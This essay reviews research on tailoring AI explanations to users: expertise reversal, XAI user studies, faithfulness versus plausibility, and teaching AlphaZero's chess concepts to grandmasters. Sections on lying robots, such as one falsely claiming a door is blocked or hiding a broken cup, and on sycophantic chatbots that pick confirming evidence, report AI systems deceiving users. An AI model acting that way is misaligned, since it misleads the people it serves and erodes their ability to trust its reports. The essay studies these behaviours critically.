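The result comes from only 15 pairs per group. Wittwer compared the accurate group with the other two combined and found a statistically significant difference. Judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, the 2.1-point gap between the accurate and underestimated groups alone falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Every adviser saw scores of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether underestimating someone's knowledge is worse than having to guess it.

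Surprisingly, the laypeople whose knowledge was overestimated didn't make up for it by asking questions, unlike the partners in the postcard experiment. They asked fewer than four on average over six topics, and still knew less at the end. Wittwer suggests that typing questions took effort, and that people may not have noticed how much they had missed. Chatbot users also type their questions, and they too may not notice what they have missed.

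Test scores also show only how much people know, and misconceptions are harder to deal with than gaps in knowledge. In *Diagnosis and repair?*, Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that tutors and online advisers generally fail to notice a layperson's misconceptions. Those who do notice often state the correct information without explaining what is wrong with the layperson's view.

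### Help that gets in the way

Research on teaching has found the same pattern with many more learners. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews the expertise reversal effect, in which teaching methods that help beginners can stop helping people who know more, and can even hold them back.

Kalyuga explains the effect by the limits of working memory, which holds the few things a person can attend to at once. Knowledge in long-term memory eases this limit, because someone who knows a subject can treat many details as a single unit. For beginners, who have no such units, guidance substitutes for the missing knowledge. Without it, they have to search for an answer by trial and error, which uses up the attention they need for learning.

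Experts, by contrast, already have a way of handling the material, so when someone gives them another, they have to work out how the two correspond. Suppose the bank's letter explains "debt-to-income ratio" at length, which the applicant needs. An accountant who reads the same letter has to check whether the bank means what accountants mean by the term, and may lose track of why it refused the loan. Similarly, putting text inside a diagram spares a beginner from looking back and forth between the two, but someone who can already read the diagram would do better without the text.

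Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean skill at one narrow class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. This is another reason not to give each user a single expertise score.

Two older experiments show the reversal. Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave schoolchildren different versions of a text about heart disease. Children who knew little about the subject learned more from the version that spelled out how each sentence connected to the next. Those who knew more did better with a version that had gaps when questions required deeper understanding, probably because they had to fill the gaps themselves. In 2001 Kalyuga and colleagues reported that inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, but that solving problems became more effective as they gained experience.

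Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 60 experiments in *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by about half a standard deviation, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less help, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This result is the strongest general reason to expect fitted explanations to work.

These findings call for caution because much of the help studied was worked examples and hints, and only some was explanation. People who know a lot about a subject may also differ from beginners in interest or ability, as well as in knowledge. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, point out that although the overall effect was large, earlier researchers had never created the expertise themselves by training a randomly chosen group of people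 and leaving the others untrained.

There is little evidence that pupils learn better when lessons match a visual or verbal "learning style", though many teachers believe they do. In 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues looked for experiments in which one kind of learner did best with one method and another kind with the other, and found almost none. Differences in prior knowledge do produce this pattern, which is evidence for fitting explanations to what people already know.

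### Teaching people about the machine

Most experiments with AI systems vary what an explanation contains and give everyone in a group the same version, so they don't test whether people understand better when explanations are fitted to what they know.

The music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues included a short lesson on how the program worked. The people whose understanding improved most were also the most likely to get the program to play what they liked. But this is only a correlation. People who were keen on the task may have both learned more and put more effort into adjusting the program.

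In a 2013 follow-up, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of the program's working the explanations covered (completeness) and how truthfully they described it (soundness). People given more complete explanations had better mental models and thought the explanations more worth the effort of reading. When explanations were oversimplified and very unsound, people reported more mental effort and lost trust in them, which is some evidence against the idea that simpler is better. But only 17 people took part, spread over four versions, so the results are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring effects.

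Kulesza and colleagues later built an email-sorting program that showed which words it relied on and let users change how much each word counted. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* (2015), they report that its users understood it 52% better than users of a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The explanations may account for only part of the improvement, because users could also change how the program worked.

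*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a newer study, did something similar with a chatbot and 246 participants. They read the instructions that set up the chatbot's character, predicted how it would behave, talked to it and then judged its behaviour. Some also saw a chart of how strongly six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, registered in the model's internal activity just before it replied. The chart stayed fixed for one group and changed after every message for another.

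Both charts made people better at predicting and judging the chatbot, by 0.36 standard deviations, and made them less overconfident. The changing chart was more effective than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. These are modest effects on a task that measures understanding fairly directly. But like the lesson on the music recommender, the charts changed people's mental models without being fitted to what each person already knew.

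In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Xinru Wang and Ming Yin came closer to testing the role of background knowledge. They tried four common types of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting what kind of forest covers a piece of land. People thought they knew more about reoffending. Explanations that showed how much each feature contributed helped somewhat on that task, but many of the explanations didn't help on the forest task. This suggests that people need some knowledge of a subject before an explanation can help them much. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and Wang and Yin didn't adapt the explanations for people who knew nothing about forests.

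### Explanations that look wrong

Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when explanations fit poorly in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations*. People saw an image classifier's answers and the parts of each picture it had supposedly relied on. Some were shown parts that a human would also have looked at, while others were shown parts that made little sense. People who saw the senseless explanations underestimated how often the classifier was right, even though they had seen its answers.

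This experiment measured people's opinion of the classifier's accuracy, so it doesn't show that coherent explanations helped them understand the classifier better. A low opinion might be reasonable in some cases. If a classifier recognises dogs by the sofa behind them, its record so far is a poor guide to how it will do outdoors. The saliency map experiment by Yang and colleagues did measure predictions, and the maps helped mainly when the classifier was wrong.

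In a later experiment, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani and colleagues had people use a video recognition tool to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. People who first saw tasks the tool did well understood its strengths more accurately, but they also relied on it too much and made more errors. People who saw its weaknesses first underrated it but made fewer errors. Measuring only understanding or only errors would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

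Trust is an even less reliable guide. Karny and colleagues cite research in which inaccurate explanations of an AI system raised people's trust in it. They also cite work in which trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the system's answer, and much less on the quality of its reasoning. So an explanation that fits what someone already believes will probably raise their trust, whether or not they learn anything from it.

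### What people want when the output surprises them

Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested whether explanations should fit what people expected to happen. People often ask "why?" because they expected something else, so their expectations may affect which explanation they want. In *"That's (Not) the Output I Expected!"* (2021), 181 people saw how a program had classified various texts, along with either a factual explanation, which gave the reason for the output, or a counterfactual one. Riveiro and Thill predicted that people would prefer factual explanations when the output matched their expectations and counterfactual ones when it didn't.

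The first half of the prediction was correct. But when the output was unexpected, people found neither kind of explanation appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain some of what people needed.

In a second study, published in 2022, Riveiro and Thill asked people what explanations they would like for a program's output. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the text had produced it. When it didn't match, people who chose from a list of explanations disagreed about which they wanted. Those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an explanation of how the program works internally.

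That preference makes sense if an unexpected output makes people doubt their picture of the program. Suppose the bank turns down the applicant's sister, who has no debts. "Had you earned $200 more" would answer a question about the sister's case, but the applicant may now be wondering how the system works. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* also lists surprise among the triggers for wanting an explanation, and questions whether systems should display one all the time. Surprise isn't the only trigger, though, since people in the map study by Chakraborti and colleagues sometimes asked for an explanation of the route they should have expected.

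Both of Riveiro and Thill's studies recorded what people preferred or found appropriate, so they can't show which explanations would have taught people most. Preferences and learning can differ. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* describes an experiment on nutrition in which some people saw only an AI system's recommendations, some saw recommendations with explanations, and some saw only the explanations. Although few people would ask for an assistant that withholds its advice, the last group made the best decisions and learned the most, presumably because they had to work out the answer themselves.

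### Language models writing for a particular reader

Language models can easily produce a version of an explanation for each reader, which makes the question more practical than it was in 2005. In *Know Your Audience*, Tal August and colleagues (2024) had models summarise scientific papers at different levels of difficulty and gave the summaries to readers with different amounts of background. Readers who knew little about a topic had the best experience with the simplest text. Readers who knew the topic tended to skip over some details in the plainest versions, such as the limitations of a study. This resembles expertise reversal, although reading experience isn't the same as understanding.

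Other results are less favourable. *ELI-Why* (Joshi et al., 2025) tested whether models can explain at a requested level. GPT-4 answered "why" questions for primary school, high school and graduate school readers. Human judges thought its answers suited the intended level only half the time, compared with 79% for answers put together by lay people. People who judged the answers as learners also found GPT-4's about 20% less suited to their needs. Across several model families, the versions for different readers scored almost the same on automatic measures of reading level.

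GPT-4 is an old model now, and newer ones may do better, but the result still matters for anyone designing an experiment. If the "expert" and "beginner" versions are nearly the same text, a study that compares them will find no benefit even if fitting works. Wittwer could rule out this problem by counting technical terms.

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Robert Nimmo and colleagues question whether personalising explanations is worth the effort. They had 149 people use a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. Of the many user characteristics they recorded, only age and the personality trait of openness affected how well people understood the system. This is a useful warning against elaborate user profiles. But the researchers didn't tailor the explanations to each user, so a characteristic that made no difference to how well people understood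 one explanation could still affect which of two explanations suits a person better.

Vedant Bahel and colleagues (2024) adapted the explanations in a tutoring program that gave students hints and justified them. The changes were for students who scored low on conscientiousness and on "need for cognition", the enjoyment of effortful thinking, because such students tended to ignore the explanations. With the adapted version, these students looked at the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more. However, the program adapted to the students' willingness to read rather than to their prior knowledge.

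Letting people ask their own questions has mixed effects. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (Gaole He and colleagues, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat assistant that gave explanations on request. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, and using a language model to make the assistant more fluent increased this overreliance. The researchers think the explanations made people feel they understood more than they did.

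### Better fit or simpler text?

Suppose a bank replaces its technical refusal letter with letters that a language model fits to each customer, and customers then score higher on a test of how the bank decides. The fit may have raised the scores, but so may the simpler wording. Most customers know little about credit scoring, so most of the new letters will be simpler than the old one, and simpler letters might have helped everybody even without being fitted to each customer.

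In this example, half the bank's customers know little about finance and half know a lot, and the bank has a simple letter and a technical one. The first two rows of this table give invented test scores out of 10 for two possible cases. In one, customers who know little learn more from the simple letter, and those who know a lot learn more from the technical one. In the other, both groups score three points higher with the simple letter.

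| | World where fit matters | World where simple is better for all |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who know little (simple letter / technical letter) | 8 / 4 | 7 / 4 |
| Customers who know a lot (simple letter / technical letter) | 6 / 8 | 9 / 6 |
| Average if everyone gets the technical letter | 6 | 5 |
| Average if everyone gets the simple letter | 7 | 8 |
| Average if each group gets the letter meant for the other | 5 | 6.5 |
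| Average if each group gets the letter meant for it | 8 | 6.5 |

Fitted letters would beat the old technical letter whether the match to the reader helps or only their length and simplicity do, so the bank can't use that comparison to determine which is responsible. It also needs to send a group of customers letters fitted to somebody else. Across the whole group, these letters are exactly as long and as simple as the fitted ones and differ only in how well they match their readers. If fitted letters still do better, the match is responsible.

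The bank also needs a group in which everyone gets the simple letter. Fitting the letter to what each customer knows could help, but not enough to justify a user model if one well-written simple letter does as well on average.

Wittwer's first experiment had something close to the swapped group, because advisers with random scores were in effect writing for another layperson, though they could still adjust when the layperson asked a question. That makes it better evidence for fit than most of the later work on machines. Neither Freiburg experiment had a group in which everyone got the same plain answer, although the results for underestimated laypeople give some idea of how such an answer would work for people with middling knowledge. August and colleagues gave versions at several levels to readers with different backgrounds, so their design can show whether the best version depends on the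 reader. Vasileiou and Yeoh's experiment with Greek letters can't separate the effect of fit from that of easier wording, because the adapted version contained only familiar terms and would have been easier for anyone to read.

With a language model, the bank could easily write a letter for each of a few hundred volunteers, then send half of them their own letters and swap the rest at random, without telling anyone which kind they had received. The bank should then ask them something the letter doesn't state, such as whether it would lend to a person with the same income and no loans. Asking whether the letter felt clear would mostly show how much the volunteers liked it.

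## Should an explanation agree with beliefs that are wrong?

Suppose the loan applicant is 26 and sure that the bank refused her because of her age, but the classifier ignored her age and counted her three loans against her. She will readily believe a letter that gives her age as the reason, but if it gives her loans instead, she may suspect the bank of hiding the real reason. A designer who rewards software for explanations that customers accept could therefore end up with software that tells people what they already believe.

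In discussing coherence (U7), Sokol and Flach note that users are more likely to accept arguments that match their beliefs and tend to ignore information that doesn't, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias. To guard against this, they propose keeping explanations consistent with the user's mental model only while that model is correct.

To apply this condition, the system has to know which of the user's beliefs are correct and what they are correct about. The applicant could be right that many lenders distrust young borrowers but wrong about this classifier. The condition also worsens the tension between coherence and novelty. The bank can add something new to correct beliefs without contradicting them, but when her beliefs are wrong, the most useful new information is what she is least inclined to accept.

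### Why users can't rate faithfulness

How convincing an explanation seems to the person who receives it (its plausibility) is separate from how accurately it describes what the system did (its faithfulness). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. One of their examples is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they describe the system's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation could do serious harm in court, where a judge might rely on it to understand why a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

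Users' ratings measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because anyone who knew the system well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote in advance also measures plausibility, since those are the reasons people think the system *should* have used.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by how well users do their task. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the system relied on.

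Asking people to predict the system's output is a better test, but this trick could defeat it too. Someone who knows the right answer to a yes-or-no question could learn that highlighted commas mean the system got it wrong, and predict the other answer. Asking for predictions about new cases that come without explanations is safer.

Researchers can also test faithfulness without users, by deleting the inputs listed as important in an explanation and checking whether the output changes. The bank could rerun the application with a different age, and if the classifier still refused it, a letter giving age as the only reason would be false. This test can mislead when inputs overlap, because changing age alone may make little difference if time in the job carries much the same information. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies,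 and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

### What people learn from explanations they half believe already

Confirmation bias also affects what people learn from explanations that nobody designed to please them. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 people play an investment game. In each round, a player had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness or patience. The player could keep the money or lend it. If the borrower repaid, the player's money doubled. Otherwise, the player lost it all.

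Players made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with a program's prediction of whether each borrower would repay, and then repeated the first 10 alone. One group saw only the predictions. The other also saw bars, produced by LIME, showing how much each trait had counted toward the prediction.

At first, players relied most on how agreeable a borrower was. The bars showed that this trait hardly mattered to the program. Players gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars, but relied on it again afterwards. The bars also showed that competitiveness counted against borrowers and patience counted for them, as players already believed. In their final decisions, players still gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start, and patience 59% more.

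The explanations made players' decisions worse. Players who saw the bars chose the more profitable option 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. The gap was about the same once both groups were deciding alone again. Players who saw the bars did worse mainly because they turned away very competitive borrowers even when the program predicted repayment. The program had already taken competitiveness into account, so these players were in effect counting it twice.

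In a second study, 153 German property professionals estimated how much certain features, such as a balcony, added to a flat's asking price per square metre. Some then saw a program's price predictions, along with how many euros each feature contributed to the prediction (its SHAP value). Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if the program and the professional agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the price.

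| Experts' earlier beliefs | Change in final estimate per €100 of SHAP value, if it conflicted | The same, if it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €30 | €47 |
| Beliefs held with high confidence | €15 | €45 |

When experts held a belief with little confidence, it made no clear difference whether the explanation confirmed it. Bauer and colleagues see the overall pattern as a departure from rational updating. That may be too harsh, because an expert who is unsure of a program's reliability has some reason to trust it less when it contradicts something she knows well. Even so, a confident false belief is especially hard to correct.

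The program had found that flats in Frankfurt and Cologne cost more in districts with many Green voters. Experts who had seen this pattern in an explanation also applied it to Chemnitz, a very different market in eastern Germany. They valued a flat in a district with few Green voters at €3,140 per square metre on average, while experts who had seen only predictions valued it at €5,141.

### The door that isn't blocked

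A system can also mislead people on purpose. Model reconciliation requires every correction to be true in the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in their original paper that a robot without this requirement could deceive people.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes two rescuers searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a roundabout route, and the other, who has an old map, asks why. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and the first rescuer would have to mention them all to justify the detour. Falsely saying that one door is blocked would be quicker and would also make the route look sensible. A program that looks for the fewest corrections would give the false explanation if its designers allowed it.

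Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people what they thought of such behaviour. Some imagined explaining their route to a human teammate, some imagined explaining it to a robot, and others judged a robot explaining its route to a human. About 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of the lie about the door. When people learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell unless the teammate was a robot. People were much happier with a true but simplified statement, that the two sides of the building weren't connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, even though the explainer hadn't used this fact to plan the route.

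These are opinions about an imagined rescue, and the scenario leaves out what happens next. The teammate will go on believing the door is blocked, so if she later has to carry someone out, she may avoid the quickest exit.

*Explainable Autonomous Robots*, a 2021 survey, similarly compares two explanations that misreport what a robot did. In the first, a robot solves a problem with a complex formula but explains the answer with a diagram. This seems harmless because the diagram still helps the user understand the problem. In the second, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and tells the owner that the old cup was dirty, which hides the breakage from an owner who would want to know about it.

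Designers can also unintentionally drop the requirement that explanations be true. Some systems learn which explanations to give from users' reactions, without explicitly modeling what users believe. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that such explanations may no longer be true and may instead be whatever users find satisfying.

### Three true facts

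Even a rule that every statement must be true would not be enough. Suppose the applicant now gives only even odds to her false belief that the classifier counts youth against people. She asks a chatbot that can search the bank's anonymised records. She assumes that two thirds of refused applicants would be under 30 if the classifier penalised youth, and one third if it didn't, so on her assumptions a refused applicant is twice as likely to be under 30 if her belief is true.

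The chatbot tells her about three people the bank refused, aged 22, 25 and 28. All three are real.

| What she has heard | Odds that her belief is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One refusal | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two refusals | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three refusals | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Her reasoning would be correct if the chatbot had picked these people at random. But suppose it looked for cases that fitted her suspicion. If the records contain 60 refusals, about 20 of those people will be under 30 even though the classifier ignores age. The chatbot could find three young people whether her belief was true or false, so finding them is not evidence either way. If she knew how it had chosen them, she would stay at 50%.

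If she only suspects the chatbot of selecting, the facts will still move her a little. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot picked at random and that it looked for young people. The probability of hearing about three young people is then

½ × (2/3)³ + ½ × 1 = 0.648 if her belief is true

½ × (1/3)³ + ½ × 1 = 0.519 if it is false

The odds become 1.25 to 1, or about 56%.

### Chatbots that agree

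Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. It arises partly from training on human ratings, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises several recent measurements. In one study, models gave in to users in 58% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, and in 15% of cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In another, models agreed 64% of the time on average when a user stated a wrong answer. Other researchers found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their views, and that people rated these chatbots' answers as better.

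Batista and Griffiths tested how selected examples affect people's beliefs. They gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were, and it gave them new sequences. If the chatbot had been instructed to confirm the guess, someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might get 8, 10, 12. This sequence fits the real rule, so the chatbot has said nothing false, but it has given the person no reason to doubt the guess.

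| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. So the choice of sequences may have done more harm than the praise.

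The large drop in confidence with random sequences was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of that group still had the wrong rule. But 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so comparing the groups' confidence isn't entirely fair. The game was also abstract, and participants had little at stake.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why such examples add confidence without adding knowledge. Suppose 30 out of 100 people start with the right rule in mind, and each person gets examples that fit their own guess. All 100 become surer of their guesses, but 70 are still wrong, so the group is on average no closer to the truth.

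A chatbot can also respond to each new thing the user says. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot reports some evidence, and the user updates their beliefs. A sycophantic reply reports the evidence that best supports the user's stated opinion. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false.

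Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made this less common but didn't prevent it. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users became sure of something false than with an impartial chatbot.

Warning users also helped, but only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to work out how often. These users noticed when most replies were sycophantic and stopped trusting the chatbot. They did worse when it was sycophantic half the time or less, because they still learned from it. For them, a chatbot that selected true evidence was more misleading than one that made evidence up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulated users had no other source of information, so the results show that rational people can be misled this way, but not how often real people are.

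A model can be right to change its answer because of what a user says. If the applicant tells the bank's chatbot that she paid off a loan last week, the chatbot should take that into account. To distinguish such changes from sycophancy, *BASIL* (2025) prompts a model for a probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with someone else's opinion, and with the same opinion as the user's own. The model may have good reason to treat an opinion as evidence. But if its estimate shifts further just because the opinion is the user's, the extra shift is probably sycophancy.

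### What has to fit

An explanation can fit a person in its vocabulary, in its starting points or in its conclusion. Only the last requires the explainer to agree with the person. The bank could answer the applicant who is sure that age decided her case in several ways:

| Reply | Uses words she knows | Starts from what she believes | Supports her conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Age: 0.00. Number of loans: −0.31." | Partly | No | No |
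| "We also refused three other people in their twenties this week." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We tried your application again with your age changed to 45, and the answer was still no. With two loans instead of three, it was yes." | Yes | Yes | No |

The third reply tests her suspicion. If age had decided the case, changing it should have changed the answer. She can follow this argument without knowing anything about classifiers, and the reply ends with something she can do. It also explains what is wrong with her view, which the tutors and advisers in the research summarised by Jucks and colleagues often failed to do.

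Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, defend a similar position about explaining language models. They argue that people reach a true understanding when a faithful explanation either matches their mental model or leads them to change it. They recommend using language the user can follow and saying clearly where the system differs from what the user expects. They consider it most dangerous when someone changes their beliefs to fit an unfaithful explanation. A sceptical user who rejects such an explanation learns nothing but isn't misled.

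The applicant's case would be harder if the classifier ignored age but penalised people who had been in their jobs for less than a year, many of whom are young. Rerunning her application with a different age would still end in a refusal, but her suspicion would be partly right, and the bank should tell her about the rule on job length.

The belief an explanation starts from can also be false. If she thinks the classifier looks at only one thing, an explanation that accepts this will mislead her about every other case. The explainer can still start from the false belief if it then shows where the belief fails, as the bank does when it changes her age. This makes Sokol and Flach's condition easier to meet, because the system has to check only the beliefs that the explanation relies on or that would lead her to misread it.

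An explanation's tone is separate from whether it agrees with the listener. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, includes the instructions for its sycophantic assistants. Some specify a warm and supportive tone. The strongest version requires the assistant to agree with the user's beliefs despite its own doubts and to back down if the user objects. A bank could instruct its assistant to be warm without instructing it to agree, although keeping the two apart may take some effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that training language models to be warm also made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

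The third reply may still not convince the applicant. The property experts resisted explanations that contradicted their confident beliefs, and she has more reason than they did to distrust the explainer. Bauer and colleagues suggest that companies openly discuss such conflicts with their employees and present arguments for the explanation, but they didn't test this.

The bank could also let her change the details and see the results, as Glass-Box does. She wouldn't depend on the bank's choice of examples, but she might choose badly too. In rule-finding games like the one with 2, 4, 6, people mostly test cases that fit their guess. She might enter one young applicant after another, each with three loans, and take every refusal as proof that age was the reason. The system should suggest that she also try a 45-year-old with three loans.

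## What can be done when the user lacks the concepts the machine uses?

Suppose a program adds a room's temperature in degrees Celsius to its height in metres, squares the total, and switches on a fan if the result is above 529. A room at 22°C with a 2.5-metre ceiling scores about 600, so the fan comes on. Sokol and Flach use the squared sum of a room's temperature and height as an example of an input that people can't make sense of, even though they understand temperature.

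If the program reports that the fan came on because the feature reached 600, the owner of the room learns nothing. She has never had a belief about this feature that an explainer could correct or agree with, whereas the loan applicant who blamed her age had a belief that the bank could test and correct.

Sokol and Flach suggest listing the transformations that produced the feature or explaining with examples. From a list, the owner could work out that the fan comes on when degrees and metres add up to more than 23, though she might still wonder why anyone would add them. Examples could show her that the program treats a room at 20°C with a 2.5-metre ceiling the same as one at 19°C with a 3.5-metre ceiling.

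This feature is easy to explain because it has a short formula and two familiar inputs. A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and nobody has a readable formula for most of them. Some researchers try to translate these numbers into concepts people already have, while others try to teach people new concepts.

### Translating into familiar concepts

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues published TCAV, a method for testing whether a familiar concept affects a classifier's output. To test whether stripes matter when a classifier recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The program records the network's internal activity for each picture and finds the direction in which the two sets differ. It then checks whether shifting the activity slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score for photographs of zebras. If the score would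 rise for 80 out of 100 photographs, stripes get a TCAV score of 0.8. This kind of method is called concept-based explanation.

The user gets an answer about stripes rather than about pixels or the patches of colour that LIME uses. However, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list several known weaknesses of such methods in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Different example pictures can give different results, and the direction that a program labels "stripes" may not match what people mean by stripes. It is also hard to show that the concept caused the output.

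Translation can also lose whatever has no familiar name. If the owner asked whether warmth affects the fan and whether height does, the true answer to both would be yes. But she still couldn't predict what the fan would do in a cold room with a high ceiling.

Researchers have studied this loss in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network. So human concepts can describe much of what a machine has learned, even when it did not learn from people.

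But it may work least well where the machine is strongest. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers use concepts people lack, since a network might stop storing a familiar fact once it has used it.

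*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that concept-based explanations brought people's answers closer to the model's and improved accuracy on the task. Letting people change the concepts the model had detected increased this agreement further, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy and could make people trust the model too much.

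### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. When AlphaZero analyzes a position, it searches many possible sequences of moves and replies. The researchers compared the sequence it selected with worse ones from the same search, and looked for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the selected sequence.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number in a layer of the network. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse one, the weights have to satisfy

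v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Among the lists that meet this condition, the method favours those with mostly zero weights, to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

Suppose the layer had only three numbers. After one move, they are (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) in the preferred sequence and (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (0.6, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.6). Only the middle number is higher in the preferred sequence both times, so the concept could have a weight of 1 for that number and 0 for the others. One of the real layers had 16,384 numbers. The researchers compared the preferred sequence with several worse ones to reduce the risk of picking up noise.

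Many patterns found this way would be familiar to chess players or useful in only one position. To make familiar ones less likely, the researchers used positions in which the latest AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept was useful if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
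- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. But the novelty filter compares concepts with the games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom use could still count as new.

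### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

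| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, usually a bad idea, and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

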